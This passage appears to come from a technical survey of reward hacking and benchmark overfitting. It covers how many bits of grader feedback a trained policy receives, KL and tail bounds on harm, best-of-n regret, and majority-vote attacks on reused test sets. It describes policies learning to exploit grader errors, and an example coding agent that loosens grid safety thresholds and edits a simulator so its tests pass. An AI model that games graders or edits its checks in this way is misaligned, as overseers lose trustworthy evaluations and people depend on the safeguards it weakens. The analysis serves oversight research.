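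Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a policy has learned about its grader. In random-reward training, as Mao and colleagues describe it, everything is as usual except that the reward carries no information about whether an answer is correct. Yet *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the maths benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

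*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave consistent gains. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unsettled, because a quirk of the training algorithm or the strength of the base model might also explain the gains. Any of these explanations would be a reason for caution about tiny updates that work best on Qwen.

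### What a short description guarantees

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use small updates to prove something about performance on new prompts. Suppose C bits are enough to describe a trained update, and the training set contains m randomly drawn prompts. Then, with 95% confidence, the average score on fresh prompts of the same kind is lower than the training score by at most roughly

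√(C · ln 2 / 2m).

There are few short descriptions, so one has few chances to do well on the training prompts by luck. For the maths model, C is 7,726 and m is 456,285, which gives 7.7 percentage points before smaller corrections.

Kang reports in *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that even a rank-1 adapter is more than 500 times too large to get C that low. So the researchers first trained a teacher model with an ordinary adapter, then trained a student with 3,984 adjustable numbers to imitate it token by token, and rounded each number to one of five values. The students' updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits and kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's in maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

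The guarantee makes it unlikely that a student scores well mainly because it memorised training items. It would hold whether the student learned the subject or the grader's weaknesses, because a trick that fools the grader on every kind of prompt also works on fresh prompts. The bit count covers only the student, and the teacher, which did the exploring, may have taken in more.

### Few bits, aimed at the reward

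Toby Ord (2025), in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, argued that one bit per episode is a serious handicap. He estimated that each token of pretraining text provides about three bits for most of a model's training. A reasoning model might write more than 10,000 tokens before getting a single verdict, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents working on long tasks, he guessed a million tokens per episode and concluded that reinforcement learning provides on the order of a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

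Ord called these figures ceilings. Partial credit could raise them, and some bits are worth more than others. His best guess was that reinforcement learning can make a model very good at a narrow skill but adds little breadth.

In July 2026 Beren Millidge replied that the count is right but had led people, including him, to expect the wrong results. Reinforcement learning often produces large gains within ten steps, which pretraining practically never does. If bits per token were decisive, fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers should easily beat reinforcement learning, but he says it does worse in practice. He thinks this is because most of the bits in pretraining go toward predicting incidental words, while a verdict concerns only success at the task.

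Millidge calls his post speculative, and it contains no measurements of its own. The comparison by Morris and colleagues also supports his view, though they fine-tuned on ready-made solutions and warn that a model's own outputs might behave differently. Ord's ratio concerns the resources needed to obtain information, so it can be correct even if Millidge is right about what a few bits can do.

Millidge says in a footnote that his argument assumes a perfectly specified reward. If that assumption fails, his argument should worry an overseer more than Ord's, because the policy then uses the bits to learn whatever the grader actually rewards, such as citations to sources the grader never opens.

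### Long winners, few bits

Most of the information in winning answers used as fine-tuning text comes from the policy rather than the overseer. At one bit per token, a 1,000-token answer holds about 1,000 bits. In best-of-16 sampling, the overseer's choice conveys at most 2.65 of those bits. The remaining 99.7% reflects the policy's own habits and chance, since the policy wrote the answer and would have written something similar without any overseer.

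Selecting a winning answer doesn't show which of its features made it win. Fine-tuning on that answer therefore reinforces the citation and an accidental "however" equally, which is why Morris and colleagues expect fine-tuning to need a larger update than policy gradients. Over many winning answers the accidents average out, because citations are more common in them than in the policy's ordinary answers and "however" is not. With only a few winning answers and several passes over them, the policy can memorise wording that had nothing to do with the verdict. Policy gradients have less of this problem, because losing answers also contain "however" and training against them makes the word less likely.

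### Picking one grader out of 1,000

Suppose a policy's grader is one of 1,000 candidates, all equally plausible at the start. Some might reward citations, some might reward length, and some might check only the last line. Identifying the real grader takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits.

Ten accept-or-reject verdicts can be enough for a policy to identify which of 1,000 possible graders is judging it. The policy first submits an output that half of the graders would accept and half would reject, so the verdict eliminates 500 of them. Each later output splits the remaining graders as evenly as possible, until only one is left. Nine verdicts aren't always enough, because they can form only 512 different patterns, fewer than the number of graders.

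The outputs have to be well chosen. If each output would separate just one grader from the rest, each verdict gives about 0.01 bits and the search takes around 500 attempts on average. The search takes at least 21 attempts if 90% of the remaining graders would accept each output.

Noise raises the number too. If a verdict is wrong with probability e, it carries at most 1 − h(e) bits, where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. Dividing the bits needed by this amount gives the approximate minimum number of verdicts for a reliable identification:

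| Plausible graders | Bits needed | No errors | 10% wrong | 25% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 19 | 53 | 340 |
| 1 million | 20 | 20 | 38 | 106 | 690 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (100 separate yes-or-no preferences) | 100 | 100 | 190 | 530 | 3,400 |

Going from 1,000 candidate graders to a million only doubles the number of verdicts needed to identify the true one, but raising the error rate from zero to 40% multiplies that number by 34. A good initial guess reduces the number needed. If the policy starts by giving the true grader a 25% chance, only two more bits of information are needed to identify that grader. If the true grader isn't among the 1,000 candidates, no number of verdicts will identify it.

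A training run's 320,000 bits far exceed these figures. The size of the update isn't a limit either, since a single 16-bit number has 65,536 settings, more than enough to label 1,000 graders. Morris and colleagues trained just one number and raised accuracy by about 4 points. But such a label is useful only if the rest of the model can already use it, so most of the needed information must already be in the model.

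None of this shows that trained policies do identify their graders. Policy-gradient training makes rewarded outputs more likely, but it draws on whatever the policy happens to produce and doesn't choose outputs to distinguish between possible graders. If two graders disagree only about invented sources and the policy never invents one, thousands of verdicts won't show which grader it has. *Checking the Checkers* describes how, in practice, a policy too weak to produce the output that triggers a grader's error can't learn to exploit that error. In one experiment it covers, Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

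A policy can also satisfy a grader's criteria without representing them. Training with the citation grader might produce a policy that only cites more, or one that has learned what this grader rewards and writes accordingly. The two policies' outputs could be identical as long as the grader stays the same. To tell them apart, developers could state in the prompt that a new grader penalizes citations and see whether the policy stops adding them. This would be imperfect evidence, because a policy that had only learned to cite more might also follow the hint.

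## When a small shift in the policy is enough for reward hacking

Suppose a grader prefers either long answers or short ones, and a policy starts with no information about which. Learning the grader's preference gives the policy one bit. If the grader prefers long answers, and one in 1,000 of the policy's ordinary answers runs past 2,000 words, the policy can switch to writing only answers of that length. This shifts its outputs by about 10 bits of KL divergence, ten times the information it learned. If it instead padded only one answer in a hundred, the KL divergence would be close to zero.

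So a limit on what a policy learns doesn't limit how far it then moves, although a selected output can't reveal more, on average, than the distance the outputs have moved. To relate bits to harm, we need to know how much damage a given amount of movement allows, which depends mostly on how bad the rare cases are.

### Errors with thin tails

Let U = V + X, where U is the proxy reward of an output, V is its true reward and X is the error. For the grader that likes length, X includes the bonus for padding. Let p be the reference policy, q the policy after selection, and μ the average error under p.

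The error has *sub-Gaussian* tails with parameter σ if, for every number λ,

ln E_p[e^(λ(X − μ))] ≤ λ²σ²/2.

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality. Roughly speaking, a sub-Gaussian error takes extreme values no more often than a normal one.

Now multiply the probability of each output under p by e^(λ(X − μ)) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The KL divergence of q from this new distribution can't be negative. Writing it out gives, for any positive λ,

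λ(E_q[X] − μ) ≤ KL(q ‖ p) + ln E_p[e^(λ(X − μ))] ≤ KL(q ‖ p) + λ²σ²/2.

Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2·KL)/σ, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, leaves

E_q[X] − μ ≤ σ√(2·KL),

with KL in nats. Mroueh proves this inequality for rewards, but the proof works for any quantity that varies from output to output, including the error. For somewhat heavier tails, Mroueh adds a term proportional to the KL divergence itself.

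Best-of-n sampling can be used to check how tight the bound is. If all answers are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, the winner is the answer with the largest error. With 16 draws, the largest error is on average 1.77σ above the mean, and the bound is 1.92σ. With 1,000 draws, the average is 3.24σ and the bound is 3.44σ. The bound grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so going from 16 draws to 1,000 multiplies the divergence by 3.2 but the bound by only 1.8.

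Usually the error accounts for only part of the gain from selection. If the true reward V and the error X are independent and normal with the same standard deviation σ, the best of 16 has a proxy reward 2.5σ above average, and half of that improvement is real. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result about policies trained with a KL penalty. If the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

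Unlike that result, a limit on harm does not require independence. The square-root bound also applies to the true reward V, and it limits decreases as well as increases. If V has sub-Gaussian tails with parameter σ_V under the reference policy, no selection can lower its average by more than σ_V√(2·KL), even if the overseer's score ranks outputs in exactly the reverse order of their true reward.

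For a true reward between 0 and R, the inequality that Aminian and colleagues use limits the change in average reward to R√(KL/2). For best-of-16 this limit is 0.96R, almost the full range. The total variation limit described earlier is tighter, at 0.78R. At a KL of 0.01 nats the square-root formula gives 0.07R, so it is useful mainly for policies that have barely changed.

### Errors with heavy tails

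A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. In this case, no other bound based on KL divergence can replace the square-root bound.

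Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1, so that its average is 2. A policy can behave normally almost all the time and occasionally give an answer with an enormous error:

| Size of the exploited errors | Share of answers before | Share of answers after | Rise in average error | KL divergence | Largest possible rise with thin tails (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
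| Above 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.011 nats | 0.145 |
| Above 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 nats | 0.017 |
| Above 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10 million | 20 | 0.000002 nats | 0.002 |

The average error rises by the same amount in each row, but the KL divergence needed to raise it gets smaller from row to row. According to Kwa and colleagues, raising an output's probability from q to a much larger but still small α takes about α·ln(α/q) nats. The KL divergence therefore grows only logarithmically with the output's rarity, while the average error rises in proportion to the size of the output's error.

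In such a case, the change in the true reward depends on how heavy its own tails are. If they are thin, a policy that has barely moved is about as good as it was before, however high its scores. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name is a little dramatic, since the optimisation has achieved nothing but has done no harm either. An actual catastrophe requires rare outputs that do enormous damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the same result, warns that if the true reward is heavy-tailed, its average "could even go to minus infinity".

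A strict pass mark doesn't help when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, errors are as in the table, and an overseer accepts any answer that scores at least 10. About 1% of answers pass, and on average they are 0.2 standard deviations better than ordinary ones. If the overseer raises the pass mark to 100, one answer in 10,000 passes, and the advantage shrinks to 0.02. Quality almost never reaches 10 by itself, so nearly every answer that passes does so because of a large error. Kwa and colleagues prove that the advantage approaches zero as the pass mark rises if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If errors are sufficiently thin-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted answers keeps rising instead.

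Best-of-n does worse with these heavy-tailed errors than with normal ones, but it can't produce the extreme cases in the table. If all answers are equally good, choosing the best of 16 raises the average error by 5.1, and choosing the best of 1,000 raises it by 54. Best-of-n never makes any output more than n times as common, so an answer with a probability of one in 100 million stays below 16 in 100 million when n is 16. KL divergence is an average over outputs, so it can stay small even when a rare output becomes far more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* makes the same point about policies in general, that limiting how much more common any output can become still gives some true benefit under heavy-tailed errors, where a KL penalty fails.

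Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy-tailed scores. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did a smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. Sampling can't reveal much about outputs rarer than one in several thousand, so they also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one was so unlikely under Llama that using it for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. Choosing the best of 1.7 million answers would add the same amount of divergence.

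That is decent evidence that a small shift in the policy couldn't exploit enormous errors in these two models. It is only weak evidence about other graders, and Kwa and colleagues expect that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed, as many real-world quantities are. An upper limit on the score prevents unlimited error, since a pass-or-fail grader can't overrate an answer by more than one point, but it doesn't limit how bad the answer really is.

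### Best-of-n with an imperfect reward model

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how the true reward changes as selection or training optimises an imperfect proxy harder. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human preferences and trained weaker proxies to predict its scores. As Mroueh summarises their results, the proxy reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, both for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning, while the true reward rose at first and then fell. Mroueh attributes the fall to the proxy increasingly overestimating quality as the policy moves away from the outputs the proxy was trained on. The gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, while the overestimate grows in proportion to the divergence itself, so the true reward eventually falls.

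*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how much true reward is lost when an imperfect reward model is used to select answers. The loss, called *regret*, is the gap in average true reward between a selection method and some better policy, the *comparator*. It is determined by the reward model's error and the reference policy's coverage. The error, ε, is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's ordinary outputs. The *coverage*, C, measures how many times more often the comparator gives an answer than the reference policy does, averaged over the comparator's answers. If the comparator picks at random among correct answers, and the reference policy is correct 10% of the time, C is 10, so a high value means poor coverage.

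No method that samples from the reference policy and looks up scores can guarantee a regret below ε√C/4. With a typical error ε of 0.05 and a C of 100, there is some case in which every such method falls at least 0.125 short of the comparator. This is because the average error over ordinary outputs is a poor measure of the error on rare ones. If all of the reward model's error falls on 1% of outputs, the error there is 0.5, ten times the typical error, and those may be the outputs the comparator would use.

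For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret that, without its constants and logarithms, is

C/n + ε√n

for rewards between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks because more draws make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The second grows because more draws also make it likelier that a badly overrated answer is among them. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this expression is 0.67 at n = 16, about 0.19 at its minimum near n = 160, and 1.0 at n = 10,000. The numbers are only illustrative, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the regret really does grow with √n.

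Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can do worse than the general limit. If developers make the reward model a thousand times more accurate, the general limit falls a thousandfold, but the guarantee for best-of-n falls only a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't avoid this slower rate in some cases. Their alternative accepts each answer with a probability based on its score and limits how much it favours any one answer. Its guarantee matches the general limit, up to a constant, and doesn't get worse with more draws.

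They also tested best-of-8,192 with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the model's ordinary answers:

| Reward model | School maths (GSM8K) | Maths and chemistry (MMLU) | Harder maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
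| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. The alternative method turned the 5.6% loss into a gain of 0.9%. With better reward models, the two methods were often too close to separate statistically. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the answers were either right or wrong, a case in which a well-chosen n already comes close to the general limit. The choice of reward model mattered much more than the choice of method.

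Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the earlier result underrates best-of-n because it relies on average reward, which they consider the wrong measure. People usually judge chat answers by comparing them in pairs, so there may be no meaningful numerical reward to average. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often a method's answer beats a fresh draw from the reference policy, and they measure the reward model's error by how often it gets such pairs wrong. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

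Their argument bounds how often the best of 16 answers, as picked by the reward model, is truly better than a fresh draw. The reward model scores the best of 16 higher 94% of the time. Picking the best of 16 makes any answer, and therefore any misranked pair, at most 16 times as common. So if the reward model misranks 1% of ordinary pairs, it misranks at most 16% of these comparisons, and the true win rate is at least 78%. If it misranks 6% of ordinary pairs, the bound guarantees nothing.

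Choosing too large an n still leads to reward hacking under this standard. Sriraman and Block propose drawing many answers and returning a random one from the top 1/M by score, so that drawing more answers no longer makes the selection stricter. They prove a guarantee for this method but report no experiments.

Win rate is probably the better measure for choosing between chat answers, but it leaves out too much for someone worried about harm, because a disastrous answer and a slightly worse one both count as one loss. The constructions behind the earlier result put large differences in reward on rare outputs, which barely affect the win rate but are the outputs a safety overseer has to worry about.

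### The point past which selection hurts

Suppose the top 5% of answers by proxy score are all exploits, the next 45% are good, and the bottom half are not good. A single draw is good 45% of the time. If we draw several answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, it is good 75% of the time with four draws, 44% with 16, and only 8% with 50, even though the expected proxy score rises with each increase in draws.

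Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the peak of such a curve the *hacking threshold*. In the example it is four. If r(u) is the average true reward of answers at rank u in the proxy's ordering, the threshold for best-of-n is the n at which

∫ r(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

This is the point where the average true reward stops rising with n. Khalaf and colleagues prove that the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, so it may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling.

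The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. If we change the example so that the top 0.001% of answers are good again, the best of four is still good 75% of the time and the best of 1,000 about 1% of the time, but the best of a million is almost always good. Performance therefore rises, falls and then rises again. There is a single peak if the true reward rises and then falls along the proxy's ranking, as it did in the first version. So a developer who sees performance drop can't be sure from the theorem alone that it will keep dropping, though in practice nobody is likely to draw a million answers.

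In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward at the top of the ranking. They compared best-of-n with soft best-of-n, which picks among the candidates at random but favours those with higher scores, and they tuned how strongly it favoured them. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n gained 10% more true reward than best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards.

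In a second experiment, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which served as the true reward, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When 25% of the training preferences were reversed, the true reward in some runs rose to a peak and then declined as selection increased. In other runs, selecting by the small model's scores lowered the true reward from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

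Their method for finding the threshold needs true scores for a sample of answers. An overseer with only the proxy can't locate the peak, because the proxy score doesn't show whether it has been passed.

### Too few bits about the true reward

A natural response to all this is to give the policy less information. Marklund and colleagues, who worry about the opposite danger of conveying too little, imagine an agent capable enough to find the best available plan according to its proxy. They then ask how many bits the proxy must carry about the true reward for the outcome to be acceptable. Their lower limit is

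bits ≥ (1/a) · KL(coin s ‖ coin b).

Here s is the lowest acceptable average true reward, and b is slightly more than an agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary, unrelated goal. The KL divergence is between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and b. The number a is the agent's chance of success when it aims for the outcome that is easiest to reach.

If s is 0.5 and b is 0.001, the coins contribute about 4 bits. If the agent can reach any particular outcome with a probability of at most one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits, more than twelve times the 320,000 that the maths training run described earlier could have supplied. The requirement grows by a factor of about a million because any one safe outcome will probably be unreachable, and so will the next, so the proxy has to rank a very long list of alternatives correctly.

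Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs software for an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer can forbid both tricks after noticing them, but can't list every trick in advance.

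The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent can learn nothing about how good one outcome is from knowing how good another is. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because outcomes in the same group tend to be reachable or unreachable together. In the grid example, though, "leave the safety thresholds alone" is a short rule that covers an enormous number of outcomes, many of them reachable. If a few rules like that separate most safe outcomes from unsafe ones, the groups are large, *a* is close to one, and the limit drops to a few bits. The theorem doesn't settle how far human preferences can be compressed in this way, which is an empirical question.

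Their remedy is to limit how hard the agent optimises. They prove that if some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others, then however few bits the proxy carries, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation that does better than an uninformed policy. The agent in this result incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, so a little information is useful as long as the agent moves only a little.

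Marklund and colleagues worry about missing information on the true reward, while an overseer worried about leaks fears that the policy will learn where the score is wrong. A single verdict from the citation grader can carry both kinds of information. Withholding verdicts reduces both, so it makes the policy safer only if the policy also stays close to where it started.

### From a limit on bits to a limit on harm

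Limiting how much is learned about a grader limits harm only if something also limits how far the output distribution can shift. In best-of-n sampling from a frozen policy, n limits that shift, regardless of what anyone has learned about the grader. A trained policy needs a separate limit, such as a KL penalty, because learning just one bit, such as that the grader prefers longer answers, can lead it to add any amount of padding.

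The next requirement is a limit on how bad rare outputs can be. Suppose one in a million of a policy's answers would delete a user's files. Training that moves the policy by only 0.006 nats can raise this to one in 1,000. The square-root bound still holds if the true reward has thin tails, but its σ must be large enough to account for the deleted files, and the developers may not know that such answers exist. A reward model that is accurate on every output can substitute for thin tails. If it is never wrong by more than ε, any selection that doesn't lower the average score lowers the average true reward by at most 2ε. A small average error on ordinary outputs doesn't guarantee this.

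A cap on the multiplier requires the overseer to know much less, only that the reference policy does little harm on average. If no output becomes more than M times as common, the average harm can't become more than M times as large, whatever the shape of the tail of the harm distribution and however wrong the score. Best-of-16 therefore keeps the file-deleting answer below 16 in a million. But the cap grows quickly if developers retrain on the winners and select again. After three rounds in which each new policy reproduces the previous winners exactly, the multiplier can reach 16³, or 4,096, and about one answer in 244 could delete the user's files.

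## What repeated use of one test set gives away

Developers who repeatedly score models on the same test learn something about its particular questions, and this can inflate their scores. How much the scores could be inflated depends on how many bits of information they reveal about the test and on whether later attempts use that information.

Suppose a test's makers draw its N items at random from a large population of similar items. A model's measured score is its average on those N items, and its true score is its average over the whole population. Score inflation is the measured score minus the true score. The field of adaptive data analysis studies how large this inflation can get when people reuse the same data and let earlier results guide later choices. In *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Smith (2017) summarizes the field's main finding that limiting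 the information revealed by earlier stages of analysis also limits the bias in later ones.

### Attempts fixed in advance

Imagine that a team finishes 250 models before anyone draws the test items. Each model's measured score will miss its true score by some amount of luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance of a large miss for one model. The chance that at least one of m models misses by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances (this step is the union bound), so

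P(any miss larger than ε) ≤ 2m · exp(−2ε²N).

On a 1,000-item test, a single model's measured score is within 4.3 percentage points of its true score, with 95% confidence. The margin that covers 250 models at once is 6.8 points, and for a million models it is only 9.4.

The margin grows slowly because the number of items needed depends on the logarithm of m, the number of attempts. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) that this no longer holds if developers choose attempts after seeing earlier scores. If the overseer reports plain averages, the number of items may then have to grow in proportion to the number of attempts. Going from 250 attempts to a million takes about twice as many items if the attempts are fixed in advance, and up to 4,000 times as many if they depend on earlier scores.

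### The majority-vote attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that raises a score by pure guessing. A slightly stronger version works as follows on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

The attacker fills in 250 answer sheets by flipping a coin for every question. For each sheet, the overseer returns one bit, which tells the attacker whether the sheet scored at least 50%. The attacker keeps the sheets that did and reverses every answer on the rest, which turns a score of 49% into 51%. The attacker then makes one final sheet by taking the most common answer to each question across the 250 resulting sheets.

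A random sheet misses 50% by an average of 1.26 percentage points, which is √(1/2πN), and it is as likely to fall below as above. After the reversals no sheet is below 50%, so each answer on each sheet is right with a probability of 51.26%. One such vote is hardly better than a coin flip, but the votes on any one question are independent of each other, and 250 of them add up. With k sheets, the majority is right with a probability of about

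Φ(√(2k/πN)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. For k = 250 and N = 1,000 this is Φ(0.40), or about 65%. On new questions the attacker would still be right only half the time.

| Bits of feedback (k) | Best of k random sheets | Majority vote of k sheets | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 250 | 54% | 65% | 50% |
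| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

The attacker can write all 250 random sheets before submitting any, so only the final sheet is adaptive. One adaptive step is enough because it uses all 250 earlier verdicts, whereas picking the best sheet discards the information in the other 249.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the sheets that score below 50% instead of reversing them. This wastes about half of the votes, so 250 bits give about 61%. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain grows in proportion to √(k/N), even if the overseer reports each score only to within 1/√N, which is about three points on 1,000 items. Rounding the scores to a few decimal places therefore doesn't prevent the gain. They also simulated a competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. The leaderboard greatly overstated the accuracy of the final sheet, which stayed close to 50% on the other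 8,000.

An attacker with precise feedback can use a simpler method: change one answer at a time and check whether the score goes up. Each bit of feedback settles one question for certain. After 250 bits this method scores 62.5%, which is still worse than the majority vote. It overtakes the majority vote after about 375 bits, and after 1,000 bits the attacker has the whole answer key.

Analysts can make the same mistake without meaning to. Dwork and colleagues describe one who has n samples of d attributes and wants to combine the attributes into a score with a high average. For each attribute, the analyst checks whether its average in the sample is positive or negative, then adds it to the score with that sign. If the attributes are pure noise, the true average of the combined score is zero, but its average in the sample is √(2d/(πn)) standard deviations. With 250 attributes and 1,000 samples,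 this is 0.40, the same as in the majority vote, because the calculation is essentially the same.

### The transcript bound

A cleverer attacker might get more than 15 points out of 250 bits. We can find a limit that holds for every method by counting the attempts a developer could make. Dwork and colleagues used this argument in their paper on holdout reuse, and Blum and Hardt used a version of it to analyse leaderboards.

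Take any method of choosing attempts, however adaptive, and fix in advance any coin flips it relies on. The method then determines the first attempt before any feedback arrives. After one bit of feedback there are two possible next attempts, one for each value of the bit. After two bits there are four, and after k bits there are 2ᵏ. The method can therefore lead to at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

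different attempts. Someone with enough paper could write out this whole tree before the test makers draw a single item, so every attempt in the tree counts as fixed in advance.

For one fixed attempt, Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured score exceeds the true score by more than r with a probability of at most exp(−2r²N). By the union bound, the chance that this happens anywhere in the tree is at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ · exp(−2r²N). Setting this equal to a small failure probability β and solving for r gives

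r = √( ((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N ).

The developer's actual attempts form one path through the tree, so with probability at least 1 − β, none of their scores is inflated by more than r. For large k, r is roughly 0.59·√(k/N).

With 250 bits, 1,000 items and β = 5%, the bound is 29.7 points. The majority vote gains about half of that, so no other method can gain much more than twice as much. The proof doesn't depend on the developer's intent, so the bound is useful to an overseer who can't tell honest tuning from an attack.

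The overseer has to count all the feedback, including error messages and any of other teams' published results on the same test that the developer reads. An exact score on 1,000 items carries up to ten bits, so 250 exact scores carry up to 2,500 bits, and the bound rises to 93 points.

Zhu, Alur and Kang's guarantee for short model updates has almost the same formula, because there are few short descriptions, just as there are few short transcripts. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that do machine-learning research, and uses compression to test whether an agent has exploited its validation set. It also notes that reusing real benchmarks often causes less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows.

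### The mutual-information bound

Counting transcripts charges a full bit for every verdict, including those that the developer could have predicted. Mutual information charges only for what the verdicts reveal on average. Let S be the set of test items and W the developer's final attempt. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, prove that

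average inflation ≤ √( 2σ² · I(S; W) / N ),

where I(S; W) is in nats and σ is the sub-Gaussian parameter of the score on one item. For scores between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, and the bound becomes √(I/2N).

The proof uses the inequality that limited the error of a selected policy. Under that inequality, a shift of KL nats can raise the average of a sub-Gaussian quantity by at most σ√(2·KL). If we scored the developer's final model on a fresh test, the average inflation would be zero, and the error would be sub-Gaussian with parameter σ/√N because it is an average over N independent items. In reality, the final model depends on the test items through the feedback. The KL divergence between the real case and the fresh-test case is exactly I(S; W), by the definition of mutual information. Substituting I(S; W) for KL and σ/√N for σ in the inequality gives the bound.

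In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) had already proved a similar bound. Their bound uses the mutual information between the choice of which result to report and the measured values of all the results the analyst could have reported. This can't exceed the mutual information between that choice and the items, because the measured values depend only on the items.

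The bound shows what makes adaptive attempts different. The following table applies it to the 250 random sheets on 1,000 items.

| Final choice | Information about the items, at most | Limit on average inflation | Inflation that occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick from the best 25 sheets | 3.3 bits | 3.4 points | 2.8 points |
| The best sheet | 8 bits | 5.3 points | 4.4 points |
| Majority vote after reversals | 250 bits | 29.4 points | 15 points |

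Identifying the best of 250 sheets takes only log₂ 250 ≈ 8 bits, however many scores the developer saw. The majority sheet depends on all 250 verdicts, each close to a fair coin flip. Russo and Zou show that the bound is nearly exact for picking the largest of many normally distributed results.

For the majority vote, the information bound and the transcript bound almost coincide, at 29.4 and 29.7 points. They differ more when most verdicts are predictable. Suppose each verdict records whether a new version scored above a high threshold, and on average five of 250 versions do. The verdicts carry at most 35 bits, so the average inflation is at most 11 points. The transcript bound stays at 29.7 unless the overseer guarantees a maximum number of passes. If the overseer stops after the fifth pass, only about eight billion transcripts (33 bits) are possible. The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's leaderboard,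 relies on this kind of reduction in the number of possible transcripts.

Unlike the transcript bound, the information bound also accounts for how much the models actually differ in quality. If one of 250 models is far better than the others, it will win on almost any set of items. Its win therefore reveals almost nothing about the items on this test, and its score has almost no inflation.

The information bound limits only average inflation, so individual scores can be inflated far more. Suppose a fault in the test software reveals the whole answer key to 1,000 questions 5% of the time and reveals nothing otherwise. The average leak is at most 50 bits, which limits average inflation to 13 points, but one developer in 20 gets a perfect score from the leaked key alone.

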